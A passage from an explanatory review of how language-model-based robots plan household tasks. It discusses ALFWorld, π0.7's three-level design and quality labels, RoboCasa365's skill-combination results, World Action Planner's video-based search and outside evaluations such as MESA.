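Most research on environments for language models does not test this step. The 23 benchmarks that Dong and colleagues used cover software tools, programming, web research and reasoning, but none requires a model to control a body. Chen and colleagues deliberately left robotic manipulation out of their survey.

An older experiment, *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), tested this more directly. It used text versions of household tasks from a three-dimensional simulator, such as heating an item and putting it on a table. An agent learned the tasks in text, then chose actions in the simulator. It handled new situations better than an agent trained only in the visual environment, and the text training was much faster. This is evidence that knowledge about the order of steps can carry over from text to a simulated body.

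Separate components recognised the objects and carried out the movements, so the text agent only had to choose steps such as "open the fridge". Text practice can teach a robot to open the fridge before reaching for the milk, but not how hard to pull the door.

Predicting the effects of such steps in text now seems fairly easy. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models trained on records of ALFWorld and a simulated science laboratory predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy. Small errors can still build up over a long sequence, as in other learned world models. The text also describes the result of each action in a few words, for example that the cup is now on the table. In a real kitchen, the robot has to find out from its cameras whether the cup is there and still upright.

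## From training data to plans carried out by robots

Robot developers usually divide a household task among several models. A high-level model looks at the scene and names the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door", and an action model turns that instruction and camera images into movements. Some robots also have a world model that predicts how the scene should look once the subtask is finished. The Rubik's Cube hand and SIMA 2 similarly separated choosing steps from carrying them out. Such a robot may plan at one level and only react at another, so its overall success rate does not show where planning happens or what training produced it.

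### How an action model learns

The action model is usually a vision-language-action model. Developers train it to imitate recorded robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write the objective for their action model as

maximise E[log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, Cₜ)]

Here *a* stands for a short sequence of movements, *o* for recent camera images and joint readings, and *C* for the accompanying instructions. *E* is the average over the training data. The model outputs 50 movements at a time, which take one second on most of the robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model produces the next set.

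This objective rewards the model for matching what the demonstrator did next. It rewards looking ahead only where that helps predict the next movement. The same is true of the objective for a language model trained on recipes, which rewards looking ahead only where that helps predict the next word.

### The levels of π0.7

The company Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. It has all three levels.

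| Component | What it produces | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| High-level policy | The next subtask, in words | Recordings divided into described subtasks and, for some new tasks, a person's instructions |
| World model, 14 billion parameters | Images of the scene at the end of the subtask | Web images and video, films of people doing chores, robot recordings |
| Action model, 5 billion parameters | The next second or so of movement | Robot demonstrations, earlier models' attempts, films of people, web data |

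The world model makes a new set of images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to make on four high-end processors, and the robot keeps moving during that time.

None of these components has a built-in way to compare alternatives. The high-level policy outputs one subtask. The world model receives that subtask, not a proposed movement, and generates a single future in which the subtask is done. This gives the action model a goal, but the world model can't predict whether a particular reach will knock over a cup. If π0.7 plans by comparing possible futures, it does so inside its networks, and Ai and colleagues tested only its behaviour.

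The generated images were still critical to success when the researchers asked for food to be moved from the microwave to the fridge, although robots in the training data had only moved it from the fridge to the microwave. LIBERO-PRO found that many earlier action models do not follow an instruction that conflicts with their training. Here, the world model's web pretraining helped to overcome that tendency.

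### Labels for good and bad attempts

Bad examples ruined long plans in the text experiments by Men and colleagues. The training data for π0.7 also contains failures, clumsy demonstrations and attempts by earlier models, but it is labeled with the length of each attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the recording. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recorded attempts reached. With these labels, the model can learn from poor attempts without treating them as examples to copy.

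Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as lower-quality demonstrations were added, while adding data could make the models without labels worse. This is good evidence that labels let developers use more of their data, though folding a shirt the robot has practised needs little planning.

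Another experiment tested the effect of task variety in the robot data. The researchers trained one model without the 20% of the data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both models had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on short tasks that were new to it. Few robot studies separate variety from quantity this cleanly. The result supports the view that varied training matters, although the researchers varied tasks and not, strictly speaking, environments.

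### New tasks, with and without a coach

π0.7 could press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, spin a desk fan and wipe a pair of headphones without any demonstrations of these tasks. Each task involves applying one or two familiar movements to a new object. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure the tasks were new to the model, because similar movements may appear under another name in such a large dataset.

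Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer is a longer task, with several stages that take up to five minutes in total. According to Ai and colleagues, simply asking the robot to do it does not work, but a person could coach it through the task with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel, and much better than with the company's earlier models.

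The action model could evidently carry out most of the steps, so its main weakness was choosing the next one. But a person coaching the robot also notices when a grasp has failed and can repeat the instruction, so coaching corrects some failures of perception too.

The researchers then trained the high-level policy on the coached runs, without recording any new remote-controlled movements. On five tasks, the robot performed about as well alone as it had with a coach. Teaching a chore this way takes little effort, but the researchers tested the policy on the same chores it had practised, so it may have learned their steps as a routine. To test planning, they could coach the robot through using several appliances and then have it use a different one unaided.

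Ai and colleagues report success rates above 90% for many familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for new tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot. Most of the results appear only in charts, and the text does not give the number of trials the robot had. The most precise comparison is for folding a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms whose training data included no laundry. The robot succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, made three attempts each by remote control and succeeded 80.6% of the time. Thirty pass-or-fail attempts can't give exactly 80.6%, so the match is approximate. Even if the robot also had 30 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The result shows that a skill can carry over to a new body, which is different from planning a new task.

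### Single skills and whole chores

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results on combining skills. Its simulator has 2,500 kitchens for training and 10 for testing. Of its 365 tasks, 65 need a single skill, such as turning a knob, and 300 are composite tasks that need several. The researchers pretrained GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on 300 of the 365 tasks. They tested it on 50 tasks, before and after fine-tuning it on demonstrations in the test kitchens.

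| Training | Single skills | Composite tasks included in pretraining | Composite tasks left out of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Pretraining, then 50 demonstrations per test task | 56.9% | 25.4% | 22.7% |
| Pretraining, then 500 per test task | 68.5% | 40.6% | 42.1% |
| No pretraining, 500 per test task | 60.6% | 35.0% | 33.3% |

The 42.1% in the last column is for tasks that were missing from pretraining, but the model then trained on up to 500 demonstrations of each one. Only the 0.2% measures whether it could combine its skills without such demonstrations. Pretraining roughly tripled the value of each later demonstration, but the model still needed demonstrations of the whole chore.

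Compounding errors explain part of the failure. If the steps were independent, a model that succeeds at each skill 42% of the time would complete about 18% of tasks with two skills, 7% with three and 1% with five. The composite tasks have from two to 15 subtasks, so a score of zero is lower than we would expect from compounding alone, at least on the short ones.

The same model did slightly better in another experiment, where it trained only on human demonstrations and was tested in the kitchens it had trained in. It completed 9.6% of the composite tasks it had practised and 4.4% of those it had not. The later drop may be due to the unfamiliar kitchens, to the 1,615 hours of computer-generated demonstrations of single skills that the researchers added to the pretraining in the table, or to both.

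Here too, success rose with the number of pretraining tasks. With 50 demonstrations per test task, success on composite tasks left out of pretraining was 11.2% with no pretraining, 23.8% after pretraining on 50 tasks and 32.3% after pretraining on 300. The 300-task set also contained more demonstrations, so this comparison is weaker evidence that variety helps than the one for π0.7.

Nasiriany and colleagues also trained the model on short tasks first and longer ones later, without returning to the earlier tasks. Its success rate on single skills began at 41.5%, fell to 13.9% after training on tasks with two or three stages, and ended at 10.6%. Its success rate on tasks with six or more stages reached only 4.3%. A curriculum that moves from short to long tasks needs to keep including the short ones, because the long ones depend on them. The researchers did not train a model on the same tasks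 in mixed order, so the effect of the ordering itself is unknown.

The simulated practice helped in a real kitchen. A robot arm trained on 140 real demonstrations averaged a 61.8% success rate on four tasks, and adding simulated data raised this to 79.8%. The longest task, moving two items from the sink to a dish rack, improved only from 55% to 65%, or two more successes with 20 trials per task.

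### Searching before each movement

Engineers can add the missing comparison of futures themselves. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, built a system that does this before the robot moves:

1. Gemini 3.0 Flash proposes an action, such as moving the gripper to a point above a basket.
2. A world model generates a video of what would happen.
3. Gemini reviews the video and corrects the action. If the gripper would hit the basket's rim, for instance, Gemini raises the target.
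4. A program picks several targets close to the corrected one, and the world model generates a video for each. Where the robot has a trained grasping policy, the video continues through the grasp.
5. Gemini picks the best outcome, the robot carries out that action, and the process repeats.

This is full decision-time planning. Gemini learned during pretraining to propose and judge actions, the world model learned from robot recordings to predict, and people wrote the search procedure.

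The researchers compared it with several alternatives, including π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. DreamSteer uses a world model to rank movements that π0.5 proposes. The most informative alternative is the same planner without the videos. It uses the same Gemini model and grasping policy but carries out its proposals directly.

| Method | Two familiar tasks in a row | Objects moved | New tasks, simulated | New tasks, real robot |
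|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10% | 0% |
| DreamSteer | 20% | 10.7% | 18% | 5% |
| Planner without videos | 42% | 37.7% | 40% | 10% |
| World Action Planner | 72% | 82% | 78% | 65% |

Each simulated task had 50 trials. The real robot had 20 trials on each of two tasks, so the figures in the last column correspond to 26 successes out of 40 with the videos and 4 out of 40 without. The planner without videos made common mistakes such as collisions even though the researchers had warned it about them. Looking ahead clearly helped, but DreamSteer's low scores suggest that it is of little use when all the candidate movements head for the wrong place.

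The results for π0.5 also show how separate skills can fail to combine. It succeeded at 95.8% of the training tasks, so two in a row should work about 92% of the time. On four of the five pairs, it succeeded at most 4% of the time. It usually finished the first task and then almost stopped moving, even though another model signalled when to start the second. No demonstration had shown the arm moving from the end of one task to the start of the next. On the remaining pair, which ended with closing a drawer near the gripper, it succeeded 44% of the time. Short skills also failed to combine in the text-based crafting tasks, where the model had to work out the order itself. π0.5 was given the order and could perform both skills, but it usually failed to move from one to the next.

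Zhang, Huang and Du tested their own system on tasks much simpler than household chores. Both tasks on the real robot were to put a can in a basket. They had also trained the world model on attempts made in the test setting, using 10 failed attempts on the real robot and 50 exploratory ones in each simulated task, so only the tasks were new. Generating the videos is also slow.

### How much searching a robot can afford

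The search is feasible because it covers only two or three numbers, such as the gripper's position on a plane and its rotation. Halving the distance between neighbouring candidates takes four times as many candidates in two dimensions and eight times as many in three. A sequence of 40 movements with seven numbers each has 280 dimensions, so halving the distance would take 2²⁸⁰ times as many. A trained policy can supply those movements once the planner has picked a good starting point.

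Reviewing and correcting one video gave success rates of 58–66% in the simulated tests, and adding the nearby candidates raised them to 72–82%. An older method, VLMPC, samples movements more widely. With 16 samples per decision, it reached 46% on pairs of tasks and 50% with moved objects, although it used the simulator's exact predictions instead of a learned world model. On those tests, how the planner searched mattered more than perfect prediction. On the new tasks, VLMPC reached 76%, and the two methods performed almost equally.

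*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design, V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts how actions will change a compressed representation of the scene instead of generating video. The planner then adjusts a sequence of actions until the predicted result approaches a goal image. This is close to LeCun's proposal. The need for a goal image is a drawback for long chores because, for example, a picture of a finished cup of coffee does not show that the tank needed filling first.

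Other systems use prediction at other levels. τ0-VLA, from Qin and colleagues, sometimes searches with a world model to pick its next subtask. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 combines written reasoning with generating movements. Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but skips the prediction when it acts, so prediction affects what it learns but doesn't give it possible futures to compare when it chooses an action.

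### Why prediction might carry over better than imitation

Zhang, Huang and Du also give a mathematical argument for planning. Suppose a robot has K practice episodes to divide among C tasks in one kitchen. The tasks have different goals, but each action has the same effects in all of them. An imitator gets about K/C demonstrations of each task, and a demonstration of making tea shows only how to make tea. A planner that explores the kitchen learns what its actions do, which helps with every task.

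In a simple setting with a finite number of states, they prove that the planner's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, there is a worst case in which the average shortfall is at least on the order of

min(H, H × S × C / K)

where H is the horizon and S the number of states. With 10,000 episodes, an imitator has 1,000 demonstrations per task if there are 10 tasks, but only 10 if there are 1,000.

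These bounds favour the planner only when there are enough tasks, and the number required grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon requires 16 times as many tasks. The worst case also puts imitators at a disadvantage, because nothing they learn from one task helps with another. In practice, a pretrained model that can fetch a cup would probably learn to fetch a plate more easily. The planner must be able to recognise success at a task it has never done, and World Action Planner uses Gemini for this.

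### Tests by outside researchers

Physical Intelligence and the developers of World Action Planner evaluated their own systems, while *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tabletop tasks to test models that other teams had built. Every scene allows several plausible tasks, so a model can't guess the task from the objects and has to follow the instruction. All the models trained on the same 7,000 single-arm demonstrations of 70 tasks, and π0.5 did best.

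MESA also records when a robot completes a different task from the one it was given. The language-following rate is S/(S + D), where S is the rate at which the robot completes the assigned task and D is the rate at which it completes a different one. The published rates for π0.5 imply an approximate breakdown of its attempts.

| Test | Right task | Wrong task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks with new distractors | 62.8% | 9% | 28% |
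| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4% | 17% | 28% |
| New combinations of subtasks | 46.7% | 11% | 43% |
| New types of object | 26.4% | 33% | 40% |

π0.5 failed in different ways on the two hardest tests. With new types of object, it often carried out a complete task on the wrong object, which suggests it failed to connect the words to the scene. With new combinations, its rate of doing the wrong task rarely rose, but it more often finished nothing. Some of those tasks have two steps, and two steps that each succeed 62.8% of the time would both succeed only 39% of the time. The lower score is therefore not clear evidence of bad planning.

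Wilcox and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, control of two simulated arms without any training on the tasks. It succeeded at 64.1% of the familiar pick-and-place tasks, 26.5% of those that involved passing an object between the arms, and 13.1% of those with objects that had moving parts. With new types of object, it scored 52.4%, compared with 18.6% for π0.5, though it had only 10 attempts per task and π0.5 had 50. Its pretraining had apparently taught it what the objects were, and its main weakness was handling them.

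Pretraining on data from other robots helped less consistently. Wilcox and colleagues compared π0 with a model of the same design that had skipped this pretraining. Pretraining raised the average from 22.8% to 31.7% with one arm, but with two arms the average went from 30.4% to 29.6%. The rankings in MESA broadly agree with those from RoboArena, which tests models on real robots, so they probably aren't just due to the quirks of one simulator.

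General-purpose models have also overtaken specialised ones on at least one harder test. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.48% on the 42 simulated tasks in RoboDojo, without training for them. Among the trained robot models they list, the best scored 19.34% and π0.5 scored 6.91%. Astra's score is still low and depends heavily on how many steps it may take, and Qin and colleagues note that it is slow and expensive.

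BEHAVIOR-1K is closer to real housework, with 1,000 household activities, many of them long. Wilcox and colleagues object that it has no controlled way to change one factor at a time. A low score could come from a new room, an unfamiliar object or a long sequence of steps.

### Telling a bad plan from a failed grasp

Researchers can find the weak part of a robot by replacing one component with something close to perfect and measuring how much the success rate rises.

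| Replacement | What a large improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| A person names each subtask | The robot was choosing the wrong steps, or failing to notice that a step had gone wrong |
| The simulator supplies the true position of every object | The robot was misreading the scene |
| A script carries out each chosen step | The robot could plan but not grasp, pour or open things |
| The simulator predicts the result of each action | The robot's world model was too inaccurate |
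| Each skill starts from the position in its demonstrations | The skills worked, but the robot could not get from one to the next |

Replacing one component at a time with a perfect version can mislead researchers when a robot has several weaknesses. Suppose a robot picks the right steps half the time and, independently, carries them out correctly half the time. It succeeds in 25% of attempts, and a perfect plan raises this only to 50%. A researcher who tested only this change might blame planning for the remaining failures, which come from execution. Testing the replacements in combination would avoid this mistake.

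Most of these replacements are easy in a simulator but hard in a real kitchen, where no program knows the true position of a capsule behind the flour. A human coach is the exception, so a practical test for real robots would be to run the same new chore with and without a coach and publish the trial counts. If the robot succeeded only with the coach, researchers could limit the coach to reporting failed grasps. If it still succeeded, that would show it could already choose its own steps and needed the coach only to detect failed grasps.
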